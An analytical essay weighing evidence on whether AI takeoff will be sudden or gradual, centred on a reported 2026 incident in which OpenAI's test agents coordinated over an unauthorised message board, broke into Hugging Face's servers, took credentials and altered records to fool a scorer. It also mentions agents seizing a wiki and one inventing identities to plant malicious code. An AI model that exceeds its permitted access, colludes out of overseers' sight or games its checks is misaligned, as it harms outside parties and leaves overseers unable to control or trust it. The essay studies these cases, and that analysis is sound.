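When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in 2021, they had trouble finding anything to bet on. As Astral Codex Ten notes, their predictions matched until the sudden end that Yudkowsky expected. They eventually found that they disagreed about whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

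In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. With forecasts of 16% from Yudkowsky and 8% from the other forecaster, the result favours Yudkowsky by two to one. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky's model of mathematical progress a probability of two thirds.

This is only slight evidence about takeoff. Both men had put the chance of gold below half, and neither estimate follows directly from a theory of self-improvement. Progress toward gold was also fairly gradual. DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, though they took longer than the contest allows.

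Christiano made a more relevant prediction when he said he expected fewer sudden jumps in AI once it attracted trillions of dollars. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, as such a jump. Christiano argued that too few people had been working on Go for progress to be gradual. Overall capability scores have since risen fairly steadily as investment has grown, which supports his prediction.

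An AI's abilities can change suddenly even when its score improves smoothly. One commenter noted that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in predicting text. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, answered that nobody could have told from the trend which abilities would appear at which score. Christiano offered to predict jobs, revenue or any other measure that Yudkowsky preferred. That is a fair response as long as somebody can name the dangerous ability in advance and measure it.

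### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Supporters of both views can cite the break-in as evidence. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden code from a program. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

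OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt of METR and Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran their own code on the company's servers and obtained credentials for its internal systems.

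The agents already had a way to work out the hidden codes, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how the agents found the codes, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, contrary to Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not have considered it cheating. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined it, and a few refused.

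Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Agents had left messages for one another during training in May. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the software store after an outage and unknowingly wiped an earlier message board. Agents had set up another by 8 July.

**A selection theorist** would start with what training rewarded. OpenAI found that training reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the main model. Useful techniques spread through the message board and outlasted the agents that discovered them. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that training models while a board was active created a feedback loop of bad behaviour. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, much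 as Hendrycks's kinship argument predicts for copies of one model.

Techniques varied, spread and persisted, but this was not natural selection among self-copying AIs. OpenAI decided how many agents to run, so those that helped did not leave more copies. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together.

**A discontinuity theorist** would point to the speed of the attack. Agents went from the first message on the new board to running code on Hugging Face's servers in less than three days, while OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues also thought that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done some of the things the agents did together. Soares's warning fits too, since the agents' skills carried over to a new situation better than the limits on their behaviour did.

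But the attackers got in one another's way, and people could study the failure and respond, which they could not do after a failed first critical attempt. In 2021, Yudkowsky expected a sensible AI on the way to superintelligence to hide until it was nearly sure of winning, though he did not rule out an earlier escape. These agents tried to alter records of their actions, but mostly to fool the automatic scorer. They did not seem to be waiting for a better chance to defeat people.

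A sceptic would blame the test. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software too much like a person. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls the case more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and the security company Recorded Future calls it a governance failure. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, given some of them impossible tasks and left out safeguards that it uses for customers. It later found that its usual ChatGPT settings could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less common. Its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

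Missing safeguards help explain why the agents succeeded, but they are a weaker explanation for why agents attacked a company they had no permission to touch. Even safeguards that cut the number of attacking agents a hundredfold might not be enough. If half of 20,000 agents would attack without safeguards, 100 would still attack with them.

Similar incidents make it less plausible that a single faulty test explains the behavior. Techdirt describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test that invented human identities to get malicious code into a public software project. But three incidents do not show how often this happens, because uneventful tests rarely make the news.

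The Hugging Face case cannot show whether such behaviour builds up gradually or appears at a threshold. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of this kind to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour or it emerged suddenly. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of activity and did not examine the earlier incidents in training. A better test would put versions of one model from successive stages of training into the same isolated environment, with and without rewards for cheating. A steady rise in the behaviour that depended on those rewards would support the selection theorist's view, while a jump in both groups at the same level of ability would support the discontinuity theorist's.

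### Weighing the evidence

Evidence favours one view only if it was more likely under that view than under the other. An alarming development that both views predict can be a good reason to worry about AI, but it doesn't help decide between them. The strengths in the table are judgements, except for the ratio from the Olympiad forecasts.

| Evidence | Who cites it | How strongly it favours one view |
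|---|---|---|
| Past changes of growth mode | Hanson | Weakly favours shared gains, because there are few cases and people did all the research |
| The gap between chimpanzees and humans | Yudkowsky | Weakly favours a jump, because evolution was not selecting for technology |
| Early success of deep learning | Yudkowsky | Favours fast progress, but hardly favours self-improvement as its cause |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | Yudkowsky | Two to one for his forecast, but close to neutral on takeoff |
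| Steady rise in capability scores | Christiano | Moderately favours gradual progress until now, but much less so after AI research is fully automated |
| Small gaps between leading released models | Supporters of a distributed takeoff | Moderately favours distributed progress, but unreleased models could differ |
| Faster AI research at Anthropic | Both camps | Close to neutral, since both expect AI to speed up research |
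| Growing delegation to AI | Hendrycks, Kulveit and colleagues | Moderately favours the growth-and-selection view, though a jump could still come first |
| Unwanted traits in simulated markets | Pilgrim and colleagues | Moderately favours the claim that selection shapes AI behaviour, but gives no evidence about speed |
| The Hugging Face intrusion | Both camps and sceptics | Close to neutral between the camps, but strong evidence that weakly contained agents can cause harm nobody intended |
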